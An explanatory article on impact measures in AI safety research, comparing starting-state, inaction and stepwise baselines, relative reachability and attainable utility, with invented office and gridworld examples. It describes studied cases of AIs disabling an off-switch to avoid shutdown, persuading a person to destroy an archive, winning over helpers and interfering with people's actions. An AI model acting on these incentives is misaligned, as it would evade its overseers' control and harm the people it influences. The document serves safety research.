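# Counterfactual baselines for AI impact measures when other people also act

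## What is an impact measure, and what does it compare the world with?

An impact measure is a penalty that designers add to an AI's reward. It grows with the distance between the current state of the world and a reference state called the baseline. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and learns to maximize the total reward. Designers want the penalty to discourage side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require and nobody thought to forbid.

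An impact measure penalizes an AI for disturbing its surroundings in general, so that its designer doesn't have to list every kind of damage to avoid. The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), is a robot whose reward depends only on moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because nothing in the reward counts against doing so. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but would then have to do the same for electrical sockets, walls and everything else the robot might damage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, since no one writes rules about credit cards. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because people have already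 arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

The charge cannot be a flat prohibition, though. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set the vase beside an omelette. An AI can cross the room without breaking the vase, at the cost of a little time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would save the vase and forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. So they put a price on impact instead. At each time step $t$ the AI receives

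$$r(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. In the second, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state of the world, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment, $d$ is the deviation measure (the rule that turns the difference between those two states into a number), and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. In a made-up example, if walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point but incurs a penalty of 5, the AI walks around it. If the omelette is worth 50 points and breaking the eggs incurs a penalty of 5, the AI breaks them. The AI would break the vase too if $\beta$ were too low, and would do nothing if $\beta$ were too high.

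Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already used the same formula in different notation, $U = u - \mu R$. They added that the task term $u$ should have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while the penalty $R$ should have no maximum. Otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact.

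### Where other people are in the model

The formula relies on a mathematical model of the world called a Markov decision process. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something the AI can do in one time step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the AI's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every state. A transition rule, $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the AI's action. Krakovna and colleagues assume that one of the available actions is a *no-op*, which means doing nothing for one time step and has the same effect as the AI being off during that step.

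In this setup, the AI is the only agent, and everything else that changes, including people, is part of the transition rule. For example, one of the small test worlds that Krakovna and colleagues built is a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. The belt advances one square after every action of the AI, and if the dish reaches the end, a hungry human eats it. The human makes no decisions, so the mathematics would be the same if a gust of wind removed the dish instead. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) state that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent".

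The transition rule can still record that people respond to the AI. For example, a colleague might leave the room with probability 0.1 after a no-op and 0.9 after the AI sounds an alarm. But the rule represents the colleague's decision to leave in the same way as a door swinging shut in a draught, as an event with some probability. An impact measure built on this model therefore can't identify other people's choices directly, so any separation it makes between the AI's effects and other people's actions has to come from the comparison with the baseline.

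### What the baseline is for

The crudest penalty is the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues rejected it because an AI under such a penalty would avoid changing things itself and also resist change from every other source, including other agents' actions. Later work calls this resistance interference. They suggested instead comparing the future under the AI's policy with the future under a hypothetical passive policy, such as a robot standing still. Changes that would have happened anyway appear in both futures and cancel, leaving only those the AI caused.

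In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use the baseline only to represent what happens by default and to filter out outcomes that the AI did not cause. The baseline is not meant to represent a safe or good course of action. Suppose a warehouse would have burned down if the AI had stood idle. The fire is then part of the baseline, and the AI incurs no penalty for the burnt warehouse, even if everyone would have preferred it intact. If the designers want the AI to put out fires, they have to build that into the task reward.

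The baseline deliberately does not describe what ought to happen, because that would require the long list of human preferences that impact measures are meant to avoid. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), however, argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the baseline should also be a safe policy, and doing nothing is unsafe when the AI is driving a car.

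### Three baselines

The literature has mostly used three baselines. The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the AI was deployed, so $s'_t = s_0$ at every time $t$. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be had the AI done nothing since the start. Applying the no-op $t$ times from $s_0$ gives this state, which Krakovna and colleagues write as $s_t^{(0)}$. The *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would now be had the AI done nothing in place of its last action only. Applying the no-op once from the actual previous state, $s_{t-1}$, gives $s_t^{(t-1)}$. The number in brackets is the step at which the imagined history diverges from the real one.

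```
time step              0          1          2          3 (now)

what happened          s0 --a0--> s1 --a1--> s2 --a2--> s3

starting state         s0 ............................. s0
inaction               s0 -noop-> .. -noop-> .. -noop-> s3(0)
stepwise                                     s2 -noop-> s3(2)
```

An invented three-step example shows how the comparisons differ. A robot starts work in a kitchen with a chair, a full cup of coffee and a vase. In the first step, it moves the chair. In the second, it waits while a colleague drinks the coffee, which the colleague would have done anyway. In the third, it breaks the vase.

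| | Chair | Coffee | Vase | What differs from the actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | moved | drunk | broken | |
| Starting-state baseline | in place | full | whole | chair, coffee, vase |
| Inaction baseline | in place | drunk | whole | chair, vase |
| Stepwise baseline | moved | drunk | whole | vase |

Under the starting-state baseline, the colleague's coffee counts against the robot. The inaction baseline doesn't count the coffee, because the colleague drinks it in the imagined history too. But it counts the chair at every step for as long as the chair stays moved, which can give an AI a reason to undo its own work (offsetting). The stepwise baseline counts the chair only in the step when the robot moves it, because later comparisons start with the chair already moved.

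Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline so that no effect of a single action is penalized twice and the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. They also link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already put things in order. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will put things in order if the AI leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep readjusting in response to what the AI does. Turner and colleagues wanted it to leave room for the responses of humans, whom they describe as "implicitly present in the environment".

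Papers differ in how they name and define the inaction baseline. In their review *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel call it "initial inaction" and point out that it is a probability distribution over states, rather than a single state, when the world is partly random. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) call it "initial mode". Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier version was the world in which the AI is never turned on. That differs slightly from the inaction baseline because an idle machine may still affect the people who see it.

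### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the AI drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact one step later, so the comparison at that step shows no damage. When it hits the pavement, the comparison starts from the previous state, in which the vase was already falling. A no-op at that point would not have stopped it, so the vase is broken in the baseline too.

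The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what follows from a given state if the AI does nothing from then on. The measure compares two of these forecasts, one starting from the actual state just after the action and the other from the baseline state. The vase falls and breaks in the first forecast but stays on the windowsill in the second, so the AI incurs the penalty for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

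The designer chooses how far ahead the measure looks. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later time step, the ninth in their experiments, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the values along the whole forecast, giving the state $k$ steps ahead the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Later effects then count for less, but no cut-off excludes them. Both methods need a model that predicts how the world, including the people in it, would unfold without the AI. This was easy in the gridworlds (tiny simulated worlds made of squares), since Krakovna and colleagues could give the AI a perfect simulator.

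### Measuring the difference

A baseline supplies the state to compare the actual one with, and a deviation measure turns the two states into a number. The two best-known methods base that number on what remains possible afterwards. A count of changed details would be inadequate, because moving a box changes about as many details as wedging it permanently in a corner.

Relative reachability (RR) starts from how easily the AI can get from one state $x$ to another state $y$:

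$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}.$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, the maximum picks out the best policy for the journey, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state three steps away has reachability $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, and a state the AI can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability depends only on the chance of ever arriving, however many steps that takes.

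An older approach asked just one question of this kind, whether the AI could still get back to the baseline state, and took $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$ as the penalty. The trouble is that any irreversible act sends that number straight to its maximum. After the first broken vase, ninety-nine more are free. Krakovna and colleagues therefore work out a loss $\ell(s)$ for each of the $n$ possible states $s$ and take the average:

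$$\ell(s)=\max\{0,\ R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\},\qquad d_{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\ell(s).$$

The difference inside the braces is the reachability of $s$ from the baseline minus its reachability from the actual state. If $s$ has become harder to reach, the loss goes into the average, and if it has become easier, the maximum replaces the negative number with zero. Suppose nothing in the world varies except ten vases, which the AI can break but not mend, and $\gamma_r=1$. Breaking one vase puts half of all arrangements out of reach and scores 0.5. Breaking two scores 0.75, and breaking all ten scores about 0.999. Breaking a second vase therefore raises the score, though each further vase adds less.

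Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces "which states can the AI still reach?" with "how well could the AI still do at other goals?". The designer supplies a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$, each of which stands for some goal other than the task. For each goal, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the AI could collect if it took action $a$ now and from then on pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op,

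$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal R|}\bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,\qquad \text{SCALE}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal R|}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

PENALTY adds up how much the action changes the AI's prospects for each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. It uses the stepwise baseline, because the comparison is with a no-op taken in the present state. SCALE is the sum of those prospects after a no-op. Dividing PENALTY by SCALE turns the change into a proportion. This matters because the units of reward are arbitrary, and multiplying every auxiliary reward by a thousand should not make the AI more cautious. The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so all auxiliary prospects fell to zero, PENALTY equalled SCALE,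 and a task reward of 1 became $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the AI never finished the task.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything a person wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, thirty by default, and found that five were enough in the gridworld where they varied the number. Their explanation is that changes that help or hinder one goal tend to affect others in the same way. For example, spilt paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. Preserving the ability to pursue many arbitrary goals should therefore usually preserve the ability to pursue the goal the designers failed to specify.

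The single-step formula barely penalizes one kind of delayed effect. Suppose the AI will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an AI pursuing that goal could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1. An inaction rollout keeps the AI idle at the next step too, so the forecast includes the shutdown and the penalty is close to 250.

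### Counting losses only, or all change

RR as first published counts only losses, while AUP takes the absolute value of the change and so counts gains too. If an auxiliary goal is worth 10 after a no-op, an action that lowers it to 7 scores 3 under both rules. An action that raises it to 13 scores 0 under RR's rule and 3 under AUP's.

Turner and colleagues again use shutdown to argue for penalising an AI when it becomes more able. When doing nothing leads to the AI being switched off, the baseline is a state in which it can achieve nothing. Avoiding shutdown then counts as an improvement on every auxiliary goal, so a decrease-only penalty does not discourage it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, AIs given the decrease-only version of either measure disabled the off-switch, as predicted, and AIs given the absolute-change version left it alone. However, penalising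 every gain in ability also makes it harder for an AI to bring about changes that people would welcome.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the deviation measures of RR and AUP as members of one family, weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the actual state. Any member can be combined with either rule and any of the three baselines, so when an AI using RR or AUP misbehaves, any of the three components could be at fault. Krakovna and colleagues attribute interference and offsetting to the baseline, and the indifference to the second vase to the deviation measure.

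### From 2018 to the present

RR appeared in 2018 with the inaction baseline. AUP and the stepwise baseline followed in 2019, when Krakovna and colleagues also revised RR to use a stepwise baseline with rollouts. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended AUP from gridworlds with a few dozen states to SafeLife, a game that is based on Conway's Game of Life and has billions of states. They used a simpler formula that divides by the number of auxiliary goals instead of by SCALE, and they needed only one auxiliary goal. RR has been harder to scale because its exact form requires computing how reachable every state is from every other.

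Researchers still build on the work, mostly in theory and experiments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for a reinforcement-learning agent, for much the same reasons as in 2019. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of AUP one of five ranked objectives for an AI that accepts correction. The no-op in that version is only a point of comparison, and the AI cannot choose it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reuse the form of AUP's penalty to restrain agents built on language models. The comparison with a no-op has spread further than the formulas. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it to define which of an AI agent's actions have side effects that an insurer should price.

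*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says that impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they need fully observable states. SafeLife is a little more complex, but it is still a game on a grid. For its deployed assistants, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses side effects with a written instruction to minimize them, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer easily reversible actions. The instruction includes no numerical penalty or computed baseline.

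## When a person reacts to the AI, which baseline charges the AI for it?

An invented office has an AI and two employees, Ana and Ben. At step 0 the AI sends Ana a message arguing that an old archive is a legal liability. The message convinces her, and at step 1 she destroys the archive. In the same step Ben throws out a sofa, as he always meant to. The AI does nothing more. Ana's act is persuaded behaviour, because she does it under the AI's influence and would not have done it otherwise. Ben's is default behaviour, because he would have done it with or without the AI's message.

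To isolate the effect of the baseline, let the deviation measure add up what the actual state lacks compared with the baseline state. A missing archive counts as 1, a missing sofa as 0.2, and the message as 0. State 1 is the world just after the AI sends the message, with both objects still there. State 2 is the world just after Ana and Ben act. The penalty applies at each of states 1 to 5, with weight $\beta = 1$.

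### Four totals for one message

The starting-state baseline always compares each state with state 0, where both objects exist. Both still exist in state 1 but are missing from states 2 to 5, so the total is $4\times 1.2=4.8$. Ben's sofa accounts for 0.8 of that.

The inaction baseline is a history in which the AI stays silent from step 0. In that history, Ana keeps the archive and Ben still throws out the sofa. The sofa is missing from both the baseline and the actual history, so it adds nothing to the total. That leaves the archive, which is counted four times, for a total of 4.0.

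The stepwise baseline without rollouts gives 0. At state 1, it compares the real world with one where the AI had not just sent the message. Ana's opinion differs between the two, but the archive is still standing in both. At state 2, the AI's last action was a no-op, so replacing it with a no-op changes nothing. Ana has already read the message in both the real and the imagined step, and she destroys the archive in both. The same holds at states 3, 4 and 5.

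Inaction rollouts do register the archive. From one step ahead onwards, it is gone in the forecast that starts with the message sent and still there in the forecast that starts without it. With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues use and a discount factor of 0.9, the charge is

$$(1-0.9)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}0.9^k = 0.1\,(0.9+0.81+0.729+\dots)=0.1\times 9=0.9.$$

At the later states the AI has just done nothing, the two forecasts are identical, and there is no further charge.

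| Baseline | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Inaction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The sizes of these totals are not directly comparable. If the counting continued to state 11, the first two would grow to 12 and 10, while the third would stay at 0.9. If the inaction baseline's charges continued forever, discounted by 0.9 per step, they would add up to 9. The rollout charge is a tenth of that, applied all at once when the AI sends the message. A designer could make up for the difference in size by choosing a larger $\beta$, but no $\beta$ would remove Ben's sofa from the first total or add Ana's archive to the third.

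The two counterfactual totals also depend on when Ana would have acted without the message. Suppose she would have destroyed the archive at step 3, so the message only made her do it two steps earlier. The inaction baseline then charges the AI only at states 2 and 3, for a total of 2.0. The rollout charge falls to $0.9-0.9^3$, or about 0.17. The starting-state total is still 4.8.

### A charge that rests on a forecast

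The 0.9 arises before Ana has done anything, so it depends entirely on how the AI's model predicts her behaviour. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that she destroys the archive at step 1 if she gets the message, and $q$ the probability that she ever does so at that step without it. If she does not act at step 1, assume she never will. The expected charge is then

$$0.9\,(p-q)$$

as long as $p$ is at least $q$. The original example has $p=1$ and $q=0$. Halving $p$ to 0.5 halves the charge to 0.45, and so does leaving $p$ at 1 and raising $q$ to 0.5.

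Later steps don't correct a bad forecast. If the model's estimate of $p$ is 0.1 and Ana then destroys the archive, the AI is charged 0.09 and never charged the rest, because by then its last action is a no-op. An AI that underestimates how persuasive it is will therefore be charged too little for persuasion. The inaction baseline is less vulnerable to this error because one side of its comparison is the real office, where the archive is visibly gone. It still needs a value for $q$, and whether anyone can know what Ana would have done is a separate problem.

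Chance causes another difficulty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post about AIs that build other AIs, notes in a footnote that the stepwise penalty partly measures randomness when the world is not deterministic. In the office example, suppose Ana is undecided after reading the message and will destroy the archive with probability 0.5. The AI does nothing at step 1, and she happens to destroy it. A measure that compares the actual state 2 with the average result of a no-op charges the AI 0.5 for doing nothing, because the actual state has no archive and the average has half of one. AUP's formula avoids this because it compares the expected value of an action with that of a no-op, both calculated before Ana decides, and the two are equal when the action is itself a no-op.

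### Where the imagined history branches off

In the formulas of Lindner and colleagues, the inaction and stepwise baselines apply the same transition rule and differ only in where they start, $s_0$ or $s_{t-1}$. The transition rule includes Ana's dispositions, meaning how she would respond to each situation, while the state includes what she has read and currently believes. Both baselines recalculate her actions by applying the same dispositions to the state at the branching point. If the calculation starts from state 0, she has not read the message, so she keeps the archive. If it starts from state 1, she has read the message and agrees with it, so she destroys the archive even if the AI does nothing from then on. The starting-state baseline is the limiting case in which no time passes after the branching point, so nobody acts, including Ben.

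The baselines recompute people's actions instead of copying them from the record, and this affects the result. If the imagined history replayed what Ana really did, she would destroy the archive there too, and even the inaction baseline would give a total of 0.

Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline's late branching point to "allow for the response of other agents". Suppose the AI moves a weekly meeting to another room, and over the next month the staff rearrange their desks and change their lunch plans to suit. The inaction baseline assumes the meeting never moved, so the AI continues to be penalized for all these adjustments. Under the stepwise baseline, the new room becomes part of the baseline after one step, and people can adapt to it without adding to the penalty.

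That seems right for the desks. But Ana's destruction of the archive is also a response to something the AI did, and the stepwise baseline treats it the same way. Rollouts add both kinds of response back into the penalty, as far as the AI can foresee them, but they don't separate welcome responses from unwelcome ones either. Without rollouts, an AI that would gain from the loss of the archive might have an incentive to get Ana to destroy it.

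### Whose options the penalty measures

The figures of 1 and 0.2 came from an assumed deviation measure that reflects how much people value the archive and the sofa. Neither RR nor AUP measures that value. Under these methods, Ana's act counts only to the extent that it changes which states the AI can reach or how well the AI could do at its auxiliary goals. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticized both methods for being based only on the AI's own future abilities. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, likewise notes that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options".

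Suppose the AI could have brought about any arrangement of the office, with or without the archive. Once Ana destroys the archive for good, half of those arrangements are out of reach, and undiscounted RR gives 0.5. It would also give 0.5 if she had burnt a blank wall calendar instead. If the AI holds a copy from which it could restore the archive, the score is 0, even if nobody else knows about the copy and the AI never uses it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would separate the archive from the calendar, but RR would still measure what the AI can reach.

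The AI's own options can be a reasonable proxy for other people's interests. In one of the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, a human paces near the AI's route, and contact with the AI removes the human from the world. The AI's reward does not mention the human. An ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to its goal and bumped into the human, while RR and every version of AUP that they tested avoided the collision. Removing the human changes which states the AI can bring about later, and therefore how well it could do at randomly generated goals, so the penalty protects the human just as it would protect a crate.

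The proxy fails when the AI keeps an option that other people lose. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it. Undiscounted RR records no loss because the agent can put the tool back at any time, even though the other workers cannot do their jobs in the meantime.

AUP can also miss harm that happens far away. In a comment on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Turner wrote that vases broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in AUP's calculations, because they are too far away to affect the AI's own options. If Ana's office were on another continent, AUP could miss the loss of her archive too. Turner did not consider this a decisive objection. He mainly wanted impact measures to stop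 an AI from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, and he thought this shouldn't require modelling other agents' power directly. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more agents with different goals interact, so the models used to study it need at least two players. Turner's position is coherent if the aim is to keep the AI weak. Holtman's requirement is better suited to deciding whether the AI should answer for Ana's loss, because a one-player model can represent her loss only as a change in the AI's prospects.

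### A person who becomes willing to help

Now suppose that the AI's message instead makes Ana willing to do what the AI asks from then on. No object in the office has changed, but the AI can now achieve more because Ana can open doors and sign forms for it.

Suppose three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 to the AI after a no-op, and Ana reads her messages only today, so the AI can win her over only by acting now. With her help, the goals are worth 14, 13 and 10. A decrease-only penalty is 0 because no goal has lost value. An absolute-change penalty is $4+3+0=7$, or about 0.23 after division by AUP's scaling term of 30. If the message had instead annoyed Ana and lowered all three goals to 8, both penalties would be 6 before scaling. The decrease-only version therefore penalizes the AI for losing a helper but not for gaining one.

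The absolute-change version charges the AI when Ana becomes available to it, even if it never asks her for anything. The charge doesn't depend on how the AI won her over, so an AI that earned her trust by fixing her printer would be charged the same as one that deceived her, provided she became equally useful. Turner and colleagues adopted absolute change because of shutdown, and a willing helper could help an AI avoid it. Overman and Bayati also favour absolute change, arguing that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

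If Ana offers her help unprompted, an absolute-change penalty with the starting-state baseline counts her offer against the AI at every later step. The two counterfactual baselines don't, because she also makes the offer in the histories used for comparison.

AUP also gives an AI almost no penalty for obtaining someone's help if it can persuade that person at any time, because that help is already among the AI's abilities. If the AI could persuade Ana tomorrow as easily as today, the value of a no-op already includes her help from tomorrow onwards. Suppose her help is worth 1 point per step to the only auxiliary goal. Waiting one step loses only 1 point, so the penalty before scaling is 1, as it was for the off-switch. A rollout raised the off-switch penalty because the chance to disable the switch ran out after two steps. It doesn't help here, since the AI could still recruit Ana when the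 forecast ends.

### Estimating how other people fare

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent for its task and for the future returns that others can expect, averaged over a range of guesses about what they want. One version lowers the agent's reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gives no bonus for leaving them better off. This version uses a starting-state baseline, but Ben's sofa would cause no trouble because the authors assume that others act only after the agent has finished. When agents act at the same time, the authors drop the baseline and give the agent a share of everyone's reward. Both approaches need a probability distribution over other people's goals or rewards.

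Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, avoid that requirement by using the agent's own experience as a stand-in for other people's. They call this theory of mind, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think and feel. As in AUP, the agent learns values $Q_i$ for $N$ randomly generated reward functions. It then uses them twice:

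$$R_{nse}=\frac1N\sum_i\bigl|\min(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing))\bigr|,$$

$$R_{emp}=\frac1N\sum_i\bigl(Q_i(s^{others},a)-Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\bigr).$$

The first term is a decrease-only penalty with a stepwise baseline. The second term is the same comparison with a no-op, but calculated as if the agent were in the other person's position, and it counts gains as well as losses. The agent's total reward subtracts the first term and adds the second.

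The experiments use small gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, but its task reward includes no term for the vats or the person trapped in one. If the agent walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends, which is how it learns how much reward it loses by being trapped. The table gives averages over the last 100 training episodes for three of the six worlds.

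| | Task reward only | With penalty | With empathy term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trapped: share of vats left | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| Person trapped on the short route: share rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Person trapped off the route: share rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The agent with only the penalty almost never rescued anyone. The person stays trapped after a no-op, so leaving them there incurs no penalty, while smashing the vat is penalized. The agent with only its task reward rescued people on the short route, but only because it was smashing its way to the goal. The agent with both rescued people in both places and left empty vats alone.

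The results are weaker on restraint during a rescue. In a world where a careless rescue also breaks an empty vat, the combined agent left 52% of the vats intact and the agent with only the empathy term left 56%, so the penalty had no measurable benefit.

The trapped person never acts in any of these worlds, and nobody responds to the agent, so the experiments don't test a case like Ana's. The method would also have trouble with her archive, because the agent can learn from experience what it is like to be stuck in a vat but not what it is like to need an archive.

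Balogh defines harm by what happens to the recipient, without comparing it to a no-op. In a small simulated world where people ask for water, bringing clean water scores 1, missing the deadline scores 0.2, and giving anyone poisoned water scores 0. Doing nothing can therefore count as harm, which none of the usual baselines allows. However, the designer must list the harms in advance, and impact measures were meant to make that unnecessary.

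Measuring people's options instead of the AI's also leaves the problem of persuasion unsolved. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on people's power to reach their own goals, and lists strategic manipulation of human beliefs among its possible side effects. One suggested remedy is to add a penalty when people's beliefs about how others will behave differ from the AI model's predictions, which would give the AI less reason to lie about that behaviour.

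## Why would an impact penalty make the AI stop people from acting?

If an impact penalty counts what other people do, the AI can avoid a higher penalty by stopping them, even when their actions have nothing to do with its task. Two research groups have produced this behaviour, called interference, in gridworlds, and in both cases an AI with no penalty did better.

### The dish and the pallet

In the Sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, the AI earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode (one run of the world from start to finish). A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human. Two routes reach the goal in the same number of steps. One avoids the dish, while the other passes through the dish's square, which takes the dish off the belt before the human can eat it. Since both routes earn the same 50 points, even a small penalty can determine which one the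 AI takes.

A starting-state baseline gives the AI a reason to stop the human from eating the dish. Once the human has eaten it, the AI can never reach any state that contains the dish, and RR counts each of those states as a loss. Taking the dish off the belt keeps some of them within reach. AUP's deviation measure leads to the same choice, because the AI becomes much less able to achieve any auxiliary goal involving the dish when the human eats it. Under the inaction and stepwise baselines, the AI receives no penalty for the human's meal, just as the kitchen robot received none for the colleague's coffee.

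In the pallet gridworld that Turner and colleagues used, a pallet slides towards a human, and contact with the AI blocks it. The AI earns 1 point for reaching its own goal, which it can do without touching the pallet.

Krakovna and colleagues trained their AIs by tabular Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward from each action in each state and updates them with experience. Training took 10,000 episodes. The AI acted at random less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. They scored performance from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, without giving the AI the score, and averaged it over 20 seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of the weight $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best.

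Turner and colleagues drew new auxiliary goals for each trial, and each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Over 6,000 episodes, a Q-learning AI learned how well it could pursue each goal. It acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes and in about one step in five after that. This model-free AI used AUP's single-step formula without forecasts. The other AUP variants were planners that used the values it had learned and looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. They shared a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.67, and the researchers recorded only whether each one achieved the best outcome.

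In the Sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with a starting-state baseline. Each score was the best from eight weights, so none of the eight stopped the AI from taking the dish. With no penalty, the AI scored 0.8 because it usually happened to choose the harmless route. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, every penalty scored close to 1. Whether a penalty counted only losses or all change made little difference here.

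The pallet results show the same pattern. The starting-state version of AUP blocked the pallet, while the inaction and stepwise versions let it through, as did an ordinary Q-learner. Turner and colleagues ran RR only with an inaction baseline, and it also let the pallet through, so their evidence against the starting-state baseline applies only to AUP. Each experiment has one scripted event in a tiny world, which is enough to show that the incentive exists but provides little evidence of how strong it would be among real people.

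Unreachability, an older and cruder measure based only on whether the AI can get back to the baseline state, passed the Sushi test with all three baselines. The AI left the dish alone even when the baseline was the starting state. It loses the ability to return to that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1, the maximum, and can't influence its choice. Unreachability failed for the same reason in another gridworld, where the AI has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box aside and pushing it irretrievably into a corner both put the starting state out of reach, so both got the same penalty of 1, and the AI took the shorter path, which left the box in the corner. It did this with every baseline. Leaving the dish alone is therefore weak evidence that a penalty works well.

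### Taking the task away

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave a general definition of an *interference incentive*. An AI has one if it can still gain by departing from the baseline policy after the task reward is removed. The baseline policy is the AI's default course of action, such as doing nothing. With no task reward, any gain from departing must come from the impact term.

They replaced the penalty with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. Future task $i$ asks the AI to reach a particular state, $F(i)$ is the probability that this task comes next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the AI needs to complete it from state $s$. In a deterministic world, one where chance plays no part, the bonus at each step before the episode ends is

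$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)=(1-\gamma)\,\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}.$$

An impossible task contributes 0. Without any task reward, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$W_\pi(s_0)=\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\gamma^T r_{\text{aux}}(s_T),$$

and the AI has an interference incentive if some policy has a higher $W$ than the baseline policy $\pi'$.

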